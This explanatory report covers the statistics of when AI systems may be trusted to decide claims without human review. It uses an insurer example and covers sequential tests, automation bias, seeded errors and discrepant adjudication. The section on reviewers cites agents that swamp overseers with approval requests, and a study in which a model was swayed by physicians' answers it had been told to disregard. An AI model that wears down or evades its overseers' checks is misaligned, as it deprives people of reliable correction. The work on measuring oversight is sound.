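The number of additional cases needed depends mainly on how far the system's error rate is from the limit. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) studied workflows in which one AI model writes an answer, another scores it, and answers with high enough scores are released without review. Their simulations allowed a 10% error rate among released answers. A system with a true error rate of 5% needed 600 expert evaluations to have a 90% chance of approval for the intended share of the work, while one with a true rate of 9% needed 16,300. The number grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin between the true error rate and the limit, so a margin one-fifth as wide needs about 25 times as many evaluations. Cho and Sun also proved that, in general, no method of choosing which answers to evaluate can avoid this growth.

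They then tried their method on questions about company accounts, with a limit of 5%. One release rule, which required a perfect score from the second model, had an error rate of only 1.2%. With 1,000 evaluations, the method still approved no rule in 27 of 30 runs. With 5,000, it approved that rule in 29 of 30. Many of the evaluations were of answers that only a looser rule would have released, so they didn't help judge the strict one. The method also tested 30 possible rules at once, so it required stronger evidence for each to prevent any from passing by luck.

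Skipping the evaluations and relying on the second model's scores was worse. When the researchers released answers after several consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95, 5.7% to 8.2% of those answers were wrong. The researchers judged answers against a benchmark they had checked and amended, so these error rates don't include the uncertainty that inconsistent experts would add.

The insurer faces the same problem if it tries several versions of its system. A single version needs 149 claims without a disagreement to rule out a disagreement rate of 2%. If the insurer tests ten versions and wants no more than a 5% chance of wrongly passing any of them, the simplest correction divides the 5% by ten, so each version needs 263 claims without a disagreement.

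### Trying again until it passes

Suppose a system with true agreement of 97% fails the test on 250 claims, and the insurer tests it again on the next 250. The system has a 13% chance of passing each test, so it has about an even chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even if it never improves. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) calls this practice "continuous testing until win" and warns that ignoring the earlier runs produces extra false discoveries. A fresh test is reasonable if the insurer has really changed the system between attempts, but the insurer should still record the number of attempts.

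A rule based on clean runs has retries built in, because the count restarts after every error. Taneja and Weber calculated how long a run each error limit requires, and how many decisions a reviewer would have to check, on average, before a system exactly at that limit achieved it:

| Error limit | Clean decisions in a row | Average decisions reviewed before such a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
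| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

They present the last column as the reviewer time actually needed. It also shows a weakness in the rule, because a system with an error rate at or above the limit will still pass eventually. A system that is wrong 10% of the time needs about 5,000 decisions on average to get 59 right in a row, which takes five weeks at 1,000 claims a week. Under the ten-run rule, a system that is wrong on a quarter of its cases needs only about 67 decisions. Resetting the count discards the evidence against the system, so the rule is less strict than it sounds.

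Taneja and Weber raise a related objection to their own method. A person approved every decision in a clean run, so the run may reflect the reviewer's judgment more than the system's. Counting every draft, including those handlers rejected, solves part of this problem because the insurer's correction rate then measures the system's work before anyone fixed it. But handlers may still have approved bad drafts, and a longer run can't rule that out.

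They also warn against treating a bound on the error rate per decision as a guarantee about the total number of errors. A system with an error rate of 0.5% will make about five errors in 1,000 decisions, and has a 99.3% chance of making at least one. Testing many kinds of task separately creates a similar problem. If an organisation tests 100 kinds of task whose error rates are all exactly at the limit, it should expect to promote about five by mistake.

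### Looking at the results as they arrive

An insurer might add each week's claims to a running total instead of starting a new test. But if it calculates an ordinary 95% bound every Friday and promotes the system the first time the bound falls below the limit, the risk of a mistake can exceed 5%. The 5% risk applies to one look at a number of cases fixed in advance. Each extra look is another chance to catch the total during a lucky stretch, and promotion ends the test before the luck can even out. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test indefinitely is certain to get a false positive eventually.

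Companies that test website designs ran into this problem years ago. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) calls ordinary results "wholly unreliable" if people act on them while watching them arrive, but argues that people are right to want to use data early and that the statistics should allow for it. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey with no real effect and checked the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The ordinary test produced far too many false positives, while a test designed for repeated checks kept the rate below 5%.

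One remedy is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s and which *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts to AI agents. The insurer first names a rate that would be unacceptable, say 97% agreement, and one that would be good, say 99%. After each claim it asks how much more likely the result is from a good system than from an unacceptable one. An agreement is slightly more likely from the good system (0.99 against 0.97), while a disagreement is three times as likely from the bad one. Taking logarithms and rescaling turns this into a simple score:

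- Each agreement adds 1 point, and each disagreement subtracts 54.
- At 142 points, the insurer promotes the system.
- At −110 points, it stops the test and keeps prior review.

These limits give a system at 97% about a 5% chance of promotion and a system at 99% about a 10% chance of rejection. A system with no disagreements passes after 142 claims, and one with a single disagreement passes after 197. A system whose third disagreement comes within the first 55 claims fails immediately. On average, the test takes roughly 260 claims for a system at 99% and fewer than 200 for one at 97%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 390. The test takes longer for a system at 98%, which could pass or fail.

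The insurer can also drop the lower limit and run the test for as long as it likes. If it raises the upper limit to 147 points, a system at 97% or worse has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching it, however often the insurer checks the score. Zhou and colleagues explain tests of this kind as betting. A bettor stakes £1 against the claim that the system is unacceptable, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true, and reinvests the winnings after every case. If the claim is true, the bettor has at most a one in twenty chance of ever turning the £1 into £20, which corresponds to reaching 147 points.

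A manager who prefers to see a range of plausible agreement rates can use a confidence sequence, which gives an updated range after every case. There is a 95% chance that all the ranges, however many there are, contain the true rate. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed versions that remain valid under any rule for stopping. Their ranges are wider than ordinary confidence intervals, but can stay less than twice as wide over a very large span of sample sizes.

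A simple way to build such a sequence is to divide the 5% risk among the looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a schedule in which the shares shrink quickly but never reach zero. If the insurer applied it to monthly reviews, the first review would get 3.0 percentage points of the 5%, the second 0.76 and the third 0.34. If there were 9 disagreements in 1,000 claims by the third review, the upper bound on the disagreement rate would be about 2%, compared with 1.6% for a single planned look.

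Handlers can also read fewer claims overall by choosing more of those whose answers are hard to predict. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) picks cases for human labelling this way and corrects for the uneven selection, so that a case with a one-in-ten chance of being picked counts ten times. On a dataset of people's preferences between chatbots, the method needed about 870 human labels to give a range 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. That is still wide for an insurer that cares about the difference between 97% and 99%, although preferences between chatbots vary more than decisions on routine claims.

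Some statisticians prefer a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a stated opinion about the system's error rate and updates it with each case. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) defends this approach because the updated opinion depends only on the starting opinion and the data, not on why the evaluators stopped. The paper still tells evaluators to put the cases in random order, so that a test stopped early covers a random sample of them. The Bayesian result is easier for a manager to interpret, but the method doesn't guarantee a limit on how often bad systems pass, and an optimistic starting opinion can account for much of a favorable result. If the people who choose that opinion also want the system promoted, a sequential test with fixed limits is safer.

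### Rare and severe cases

Suppose 1% of the insurer's claims are for house fires, and the system gets every one of them wrong but makes no other mistakes. It still agrees with the reviewers on 99% of claims overall, so it has an 89% chance of passing the test on 250 claims. The rule allows four disagreements, and a sample that size contains only two or three fires on average.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they test models that predict rare outcomes. According to *External validation of clinical prediction models*, they often treat the number of patients who had the outcome as the effective sample size, however many other patients were in the study. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 such patients and ideally 200 or more. Their advice is for models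 that estimate risks, so the insurer shouldn't copy the numbers, but the same reasoning applies. A sample of 1,000 claims with 50 rejections gives the insurer only 50 chances to see whether the system recognises a bad claim.

The rule of three applies to each group separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes of side effects in particular age groups. To rule out an error rate above 5% on house fires, the insurer needs 59 fires without an error. At ten fires a week that takes six weeks, and nearly 6,000 claims pass through the same queue in that time. Looking for the fires by randomly sampling all claims would waste reviewers' time, so the insurer should send every fire to blind review and sample routine claims much more lightly. It can also use old fire claims if the system hasn't trained on them.

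The insurer may not know which cases are dangerous. Zhou and colleagues' test lets an auditor follow suspicions from one group of cases to another, and the auditor can sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 cases. Finding a group that the system handles badly is good evidence against the system, but how reassuring it is to find none depends on the auditor's skill. The insurer also needs a random sample, because a search that concentrates on difficult cases can't measure average agreement.

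### The Digital Apprentice's promotion rule

Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice has an explicit rule for promoting a system based on a record of corrections. The system is promoted separately for each skill, through four levels. At the first level, it only observes. At the second, it produces isolated drafts that a supervisor reviews in full. At the third, its drafts take effect once a person approves them, and at the fourth, it acts alone under monitoring. Moving from the first level to the second requires only a person's authorisation, while every later promotion uses the full rule.

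The rule divides the system's outputs into windows of $N$ consecutive cases that don't overlap. Below, $\rho(W_t)$ stands for the correction rate in window $t$. Promotion requires all of the following:

- **Improvement:** $\rho(W_t) < \rho(W_{t-3})$, so the rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- **A low rate:** $\rho(W_t) \le \tau_{\text{corr}}$, where $\tau_{\text{corr}}$ is a limit that the organisation sets.
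- **Quality:** if the organisation has a validated method of scoring outputs, a set share of the window must reach an acceptable score.
- **Authorisation:** a person approves the promotion, and the system records it.

Demotion happens automatically, without authorisation, if the correction rate rises above a separate limit or if the cases become too different from earlier ones. To regain its level, the system has to satisfy the whole promotion rule again, with a new authorisation.

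Weber and Taneja look three windows back to allow for normal variation while still detecting real improvement. Suppose the insurer uses windows of 250 claims, sets the limit at 2% and has no scoring method:

| Corrections in four successive windows | Improvement condition | Low-rate condition |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 9, 6, 4 | Met | Met |
| 5, 1, 2, 4 | Met | Met |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Not met | Met |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Not met | Met |

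The rule works as intended in the first row. In the second row, it allows promotion even though corrections have quadrupled since the second window. A system that has needed no corrections can never satisfy the rule, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. A system with a steady true correction rate of 1% would meet the improvement condition about 41% of the time by chance alone. Improvement is useful evidence that a system is learning, but it has little bearing on whether the system is good enough now.

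The low-rate condition also doesn't account for uncertainty. Five corrections in 250 cases meet a 2% limit, but the true rate could still be about 4.2%. The rule allows the repeated attempts described above, since each new window is another chance to pass. The person who authorises the promotion could prevent this only by looking at the failed windows as well as the successful one.

The insurer could fix most of this by requiring that the rate has not clearly worsened, instead of requiring improvement, and by checking whether the rate is low across all the windows combined. One correction in each of four windows would then count as 4 in 1,000, which rules out a true rate above about 0.9% if the insurer planned to check only once. It would still need to choose $N$ and the limits. Weber and Taneja derive no general values for these, although their later table shows how a chosen error limit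 determines the number of cases.

More false alarms are acceptable for the demotion rule, because an unnecessary demotion takes up handlers' time, whereas a missed one lets bad decisions through. With a demotion limit of 3%, a system whose true correction rate is an acceptable 2% would exceed the limit by chance in about 13% of windows. Demotion may still be slow, because the window has to fill first. If handlers read only 50 decisions a week after delegation, filling a 250-case window takes five weeks.

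### What does "sustained" add?

The Digital Apprentice measures its windows in cases, so the time they cover depends on how quickly cases arrive. At 1,000 claims a week, four windows of 250 fill in one week. If that is a quiet week in June, the insurer has learned little about agreement in November, even if the statistical bound is small.

The bounds so far assume that cases are independent and resemble the ones the system will face later. Claims from the same storm are not independent, because a system that misjudges one weather station may get every claim near it wrong. Suppose 1,000 claims come from 20 storms, 50 from each, and errors within a storm have a correlation of 0.05. By the standard formula, the sample carries about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.05), or 290 independent claims. If the system made no errors, the bound would be about 1% instead of 0.3%. Lowering it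 much further would require claims from new storms, since more claims from the same 20 would hardly help.

An average can also hide a bad period. Suppose the system agrees with handlers on all 750 claims between June and October but disagrees on 9 of 250 in November. Its overall agreement is 99.1%, which passes the test on 1,000 claims, but its November disagreement rate is 3.6%, with an upper bound of about 6%. If storms caused the disagreements, an insurer that checks results by month could delegate in summer and restore prior review when a storm is forecast.

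If three handlers produced most of the record, a high agreement rate may mean that the system has learned those three people's habits. The insurer should spread the test cases across handlers and check the rate for each. A handler who reviewed only 20 claims can't provide much evidence alone, because even if the system agreed with that handler on all 20, the true disagreement rate could still be 14%.

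A long review period doesn't make up for too few cases, either. Twenty claims a month for three months is only 60, and the bound is still about 5% even if all of them are clean. A sensible requirement therefore includes both a number of cases and the conditions they must cover, for example 1,000 blind reviews from at least eight handlers, including 59 house fires and two major storms.

Waiting for two storms could take a year, and the insurer will probably want to replace the system before then. The insurer can shorten the wait by running the frozen system on last November's claims and having handlers decide them again without seeing the system's draft or the original decision. The files should contain only what was available when the original handler decided. This test can't reproduce the pressure of a real storm week, when files arrive incomplete and handlers are tired, so the insurer should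 keep prior review through the first live storm.

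## Are the reviewers still judging independently?

Suppose the insurer's handlers correct 20 of 1,000 drafts in a week. The system may have made only those 20 mistakes, or it may have made 80 and the handlers caught a quarter of them. Measured agreement is 98% in both cases, and it would stay at 98% however many more claims the handlers reviewed.

In the second case, 60 wrong decisions already reach customers every week despite prior review. If the insurer delegates the task because it expects about 20 wrong decisions a week, it will get 80.

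### How a draft influences its reviewer

Automation bias is accepting a machine's answer because it is there. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that check software for security flaws, describes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, as when a handler who would have rejected a claim for an old leak sees "approve" on the draft and approves it. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem that the machine didn't flag, such as a policy that lapsed the day before the storm. The insurer records both errors as agreement between the handler and the AI.

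Anchoring is the pull of the first answer a person sees, which can shift a judgement even when that person studies the case carefully. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a common measure of it, the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{own first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{own first answer}}$$

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40%, and settles on 30%. The pathologist has given the AI estimate a weight of (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the AI estimate has also made the sample seem usable. For a handler who can only approve or reject, anchoring would mostly affect borderline claims like the fence, where it also turns a disagreement with the AI into an agreement.

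Complacency means checking less because the system has usually been right. A complacent handler approves the draft without opening the photographs, so the system's errors count as agreements, while an anchored handler reads the file but gives the draft too much weight. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which traced both complacency and automation bias to the way people allocate attention. The insurer can check for complacency if its software logs whether handlers opened the evidence, but those logs don't show anchoring.

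### What experiments have found

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

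| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of the last 40 wrong, so these figures don't predict how often radiologists would make mistakes with a real product. Experience may also protect people better on other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, some of which had false AI findings. Inexperienced readers called those scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called them normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

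More recent experiments have used language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, whose suggestions had no planted errors. The gap combines the effect of receiving bad advice on three cases with the effect of not receiving good advice on them. A third group with no AI would have separated the two.

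*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 736 pairs of physicians' answers, given with and without a model. Changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one. But physicians were much easier to mislead when they thought a source cited with the model's answer supported it. They resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time in those cases, compared with 92% when they saw no such support. Supporting citations also made them more likely to accept correct advice, so removing citations from the insurer's drafts would be a poor remedy.

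Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. Accuracy improved overall. But in about 7% of the aided assessments, an expert whose first estimate had been on the correct side of the 25% threshold switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also fell. Some of those reversals would probably have happened without the AI, since experts often contradict themselves when they judge the same case twice.

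Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how this influence changes a system's apparent performance. They had online workers label quotes from community conversations by theme, with five people labelling each quote. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when judged against people who hadn't seen its labels and 0.79 when judged against people who had, although its labels were the same. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people applied rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%. Unanimous approval from handlers who have all read the same draft is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

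These were online workers on a subjective task, and claims handlers may be harder to influence. But the experiment included easy questions to check that participants understood the task. People who saw the AI's labels failed these about as often as people who didn't, so a simple attention check would not have revealed the problem.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A better test uses seeded cases, which are cases with known errors placed among real ones. Suppose the insurer adds 40 claims with wrong drafts to the handlers' queue, and the handlers correct 10. Their catch rate is 10/40, or 25%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, their 20 real corrections are a quarter of the real errors:

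$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{correction rate}}{\text{catch rate}} = \frac{0.02}{0.25} = 0.08$$

The insurer has arrived at the 8% error rate without asking anyone to decide the 1,000 claims again. But the estimate is rough because it rests on only 40 seeded cases. The 95% range for the catch rate runs from 13% to 41%, so the error rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 16%. If handlers caught 40 of 160 seeded errors, the range would narrow to about 6–11%. Handlers also sometimes change drafts that were right. If a panel finds that 5 of the 20 corrections outside the seeded cases were mistaken, only 15 count as caught errors and the estimate falls to 6%.

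The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, it underestimates the system's error rate. For example, if handlers catch 25% of planted errors but only 12.5% of real ones, the true error rate is 16%, twice the estimate.

Planted errors are difficult to make realistic. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tested AI systems that review scientific papers, used a language model to write contradictions into the papers. People who read 50 of these judged that 34% didn't follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences. The kind of error matters too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. People may miss different things, but an insurer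 that plants only wrong dates and sums won't learn whether its handlers notice a missing document.

The most realistic seeded cases are probably the system's own past mistakes, with names and dates changed. The insurer should take these mistakes from blind reviews, because the ones handlers caught in ordinary review are easier to spot. It should tell handlers that it seeds claims but not which ones, and spread the seeded claims over several weeks so that errors don't suddenly become more common. It must also ensure that no seeded claim leads to a real payment. Reviewing forty seeded claims at six minutes each takes four hours.

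### Should reviewers see the draft?

Blind review prevents the draft from influencing the handler, but it takes longer. Suppose handlers need six minutes to decide a claim from scratch and three to review a draft. The system is wrong on 8% of claims, and handlers who see its drafts catch a quarter of those errors. Handlers working blind make random errors on 3% of claims, so they disagree with the system on 0.08 × 0.97 + 0.92 × 0.03, or about 10.5% of claims.

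| Arrangement for 1,000 claims | Handlers' time | Recorded disagreement | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show every draft | 50 hours | 2% | Flatters the system, because handlers miss its errors |
| Hide every draft | 100 hours | 10.5% | Slightly unfair to the system, because handlers' slips count against it |
| Hide a random 100 drafts | 55 hours | 10.5% of the hidden 100, 2% of the rest | The hidden 100 have the same small bias and more random variation |

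The mixture takes only five hours more than showing every draft, and the insurer can remove most of the bias through adjudication. Of the 10 or 11 disputed claims among the hidden 100, a panel would find the system wrong on about 8. A single week only narrows the disagreement rate to between 5% and 18%, but even that is enough to show that the 2% is misleading. After four weeks, the range is about 8–14%. The software has to choose the hidden claims at random, since handlers might pick easy ones. Texas used a random blind sample in its school tests, and a University of Glasgow project also keeps AI and human assessments separate.

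The insurer could also have handlers record their own decision before seeing the draft, then read it and make the final decision. This gives the insurer a blind answer, while customers still benefit from anything in the draft that the handler missed. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who answered first scored 75% alone and 82% after reading the AI's analysis. Those who read the AI's analysis first scored 85%, but the 3-point difference could easily be chance. Among physicians who followed the instructions, answering first took about 15% longer per case (723 seconds instead of 631).

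The physicians' answers also influenced the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system. In a sample of these cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. The physician's answer sometimes influenced the AI even though it had been told to disregard that answer. So the insurer also needs to hide the handler's answer from the system. Otherwise, the insurer will be measuring how readily the system agrees with people.

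### Time pressure, quotas and employers

Rosbach and colleagues imposed a time limit on half of their images. The experts relied more on the AI when they had less time. They did not change right estimates to wrong ones more often, but when they did, the new estimates were further from the truth.

Raising a quota can lower the correction rate without any change in the system. Suppose a full check takes six minutes and a quick approval takes one. A handler who must finish 20 claims an hour has time for 8 full checks and 12 quick approvals. If full checks catch every error and quick approvals catch none, a system that is wrong on 8% of claims has a correction rate of 3.2%. At 30 claims an hour, the handler can fully check only 6, and the rate falls to 1.6%, which would meet a 2% limit that the system failed under the lower quota.

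Reviewers also make fewer corrections when correcting is more work than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to fix wrong AI suggestions if this took extra effort. If an insurer wants a written reason with every correction for use in training, a tired handler has a reason to approve a draft with one click instead of writing a paragraph to correct it. The insurer could reduce this difference in effort by also requiring a short reason for a random sample of approvals, provided that handlers don't know beforehand which ones.

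Some reviewers work for a company that benefits if the system passes, as with the company-employed physicians in Utah. Suppose a developer's own staff review 1,000 claims, and the system passes if it has at most 9 disagreements. It has 14, but 6 are borderline. Without lying, the reviewers could count those 6 as agreements, and the system would pass with 8. The insurer's handlers may have the opposite incentive if they expect to lose their jobs to delegation, and may correct drafts that were good enough. Blind review helps in both cases because reviewers don't know which answer would favour the system. The disputed claims then need an adjudicator who has no stake in the result and doesn't know which answer came from the system.

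There is little direct evidence on how much these incentives matter. The registration of the 2025 trial in Pakistan, as reproduced by MedPath, lists time limits, fatigue and financial incentives among the factors that can worsen automation bias, but the trial tested only the effect of wrong suggestions. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that making people feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce the bias. Giving handlers their own results on seeded cases would make them feel accountable, but requiring a minimum number of corrections would not, because they could meet it by changing good drafts.

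### Does human review fail at scale?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current AI agents make people worse at overseeing them. Agents produce more material than anyone can read and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention, as Anthropic concluded many Claude Code users had. People who rarely do the work themselves may lose the skill to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which the results of poor oversight are used for training, as would happen if the insurer trained its system on drafts that handlers had approved without proper review.

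Even people with good support miss many of a model's errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from an American law school admission test with advice from a model that was right 60% of the time. With the most useful support, a written explanation from a language model, they agreed with 89.2% of the correct advice but recovered from only 47.5% of the wrong advice.

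Some research is less discouraging for professional reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing tasks like their own work. Three other studies with experts doing such tasks did find bias, but their evidence was much weaker. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check the AI's output.

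Evidence from actual workplaces is harder to interpret. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in clinics, the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help were statistically indistinguishable from those of physicians who didn't. This result is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison could miss occasional deference. According to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies an AI system drafted for them. However, the system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, so the professionals hadn't necessarily read and rejected the drafts they didn't use.

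Better design can help reviewers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a colour-coded rating of each suggestion from three other AI models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9. Handlers might come to trust such ratings too much, especially if the models share a blind spot. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) supports a simpler measure, which is to show reviewers the relevant passages from the source document. People checking AI answers worked faster with these passages, with no clear loss of quality. An AI-written explanation also made them faster, but they relied on it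 too much and became less accurate. The insurer could therefore put the policy clause and the weather readings next to each draft, instead of a paragraph arguing for the decision.

Mitchell and colleagues would also keep human oversight. They recommend pausing deliberately at important points, rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. The insurer could try these changes and use seeded cases to see whether the catch rate rises.

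If the handlers still catch only 25% of the system's wrong decisions, the insurer should probably improve the system before it gives up their review. A manager might argue for dropping the review now, because that would save 50 hours a week and let through only 20 more wrong decisions. But customers already receive 60 wrong decisions a week, which the insurer has only just discovered, and without the review they would receive 80.

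## What if the experts are wrong, or the system is better than they are?

Even handlers who work carefully and never see the draft make mistakes. Suppose a handler decides 1,000 claims and gets 950 right, and a senior panel with more time could identify the 50 mistakes. Four AI systems decide the same claims:

| System | Claims it gets right | Agreement with the handler |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 1,000 | 95% |
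| Wrong on 20 claims that the handler gets right | 980 | 93% |
| Wrong on 20 of the 50 claims that the handler gets wrong | 980 | 97% |
| Wrong on the same 50 claims as the handler | 950 | 100% |

The least accurate system has the highest agreement with the experts, at 100%, and the perfect one ranks third. If engineers fixed all 20 mistakes in the system with 97% agreement, its agreement rate would fall to 95%.

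An agreement threshold above the expert's own accuracy forces the system to repeat some of the expert's mistakes. A system that agrees with this handler on 98% of claims disagrees on only 20 of 1,000, so it must share at least 30 of the handler's 50 mistakes. An insurer that requires 98% agreement is requiring the system to be wrong at least 3% of the time. Low agreement can still identify a bad system, since one that agrees with the handler on only 70% of claims must be wrong on at least 25%. Agreement becomes less useful as the system's accuracy approaches the handler's.

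The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) describes the same problem in medical testing. A new test will agree poorly with an older one whether it is better or worse, and no statistical method can distinguish the two cases.

If the insurer knows how often its handlers err, it can correct some of its figures. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives formulas for this. Suppose handlers reject 90 of 1,000 claims, and earlier panel reviews showed that they catch 90% of invalid claims and approve 95% of valid ones. The number of claims that are really invalid is then about:

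$$\frac{1000 \times 0.95 - 910}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} \approx 47$$

The handlers would have caught about 42 of those, so the other 48 of their 90 rejections were probably wrong. To correct the system's score, the insurer would also need to know how often the system and the handlers make the same mistakes. It can't assume their mistakes are unrelated if it trained the system on the handlers' decisions.

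Mistakes that a system shares with the experts can also distort a comparison between two systems. In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect standard strongly biased the measured difference between two tests only when one test shared the standard's errors and the other didn't. An insurer would have this problem if it compared a system trained on its claims handlers' corrections with one bought from outside.

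### The trap in reviewing only disagreements

Adjudication can correct for the experts' mistakes, but adjudicating only the disputes misses any mistakes the experts share with the system. In the first example of delegation above, the system and the handlers agreed on 950 of 1,000 claims, and a panel sided with the system on 20 of the 50 disputes. Counting those 20 in the system's favour raises its score from 95% to 97%. But the panel decided all 1,000 claims and found 30 mistakes that the system and the handlers shared, so the system was right on only 94%.

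Statisticians call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. It can only raise the score, because a recheck can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but the agreements are never rechecked. In an example from the FDA guidance, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A definitive test on the other nine finds the new test right on eight, which raises its apparent agreement to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong on 7 of the 211 patients they agreed on, so the new test was right on only 96.4% of all patients. Settling the nine disagreements by coin toss would also raise the apparent agreement, to 98% on average.

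Settling disputes still helps the insurer compare the system with the handlers. If the panel's verdicts are right, they show which is more accurate, since shared mistakes count equally against both. But the insurer can't learn from them how many customers get a wrong decision.

To estimate how often the system and the experts make the same mistake, the panel also has to decide a random sample of the claims they agreed on. Suppose it decides 200 of the 950 and finds 6 shared mistakes. That suggests about 28 in all 950, with a 95% range of roughly 10 to 60. Adding the 30 disputes the system lost puts its accuracy at about 94%, with a range of 91% to 96%. The panel decides 250 claims in total instead of 1,000. It should receive the disputed and agreed claims in random order, without the experts' or the system's answers, because it would be inclined to approve an answer if it knew both had given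 it.

The panel also has to be better than the people it checks. A second ordinary reviewer, such as the second physician in Utah's prescribing scheme, may make the same mistakes as the first. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) tested this kind of adjudication on mammograms from 50,000 women whose later health was known. Twenty-two readers settled the 8,732 cases that needed a further opinion. They corrected many of the AI system's false alarms, but they also overruled its correct warnings for some women whose cancers were diagnosed later. If the readers' verdicts had been the reference standard, those warnings would have counted as the system's mistakes.

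### Testing against a better standard

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) used a standard well above ordinary practice to test an AI system for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina and can cause blindness. The system diagnoses the disease from photographs without a clinician reading them. For *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, they enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. Existing staff at each site took the photographs after four hours of training.

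The reference standard came from an independent reading centre in Wisconsin that grades eye images for major clinical trials. Specialist photographers took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes, and three experienced readers graded them by majority vote without seeing the system's answers.

Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system detected 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of such patients it detected) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of other patients it correctly cleared) was 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% discussed in advance with the FDA. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity began at 81.8%, so the true figure could be below the target. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%.

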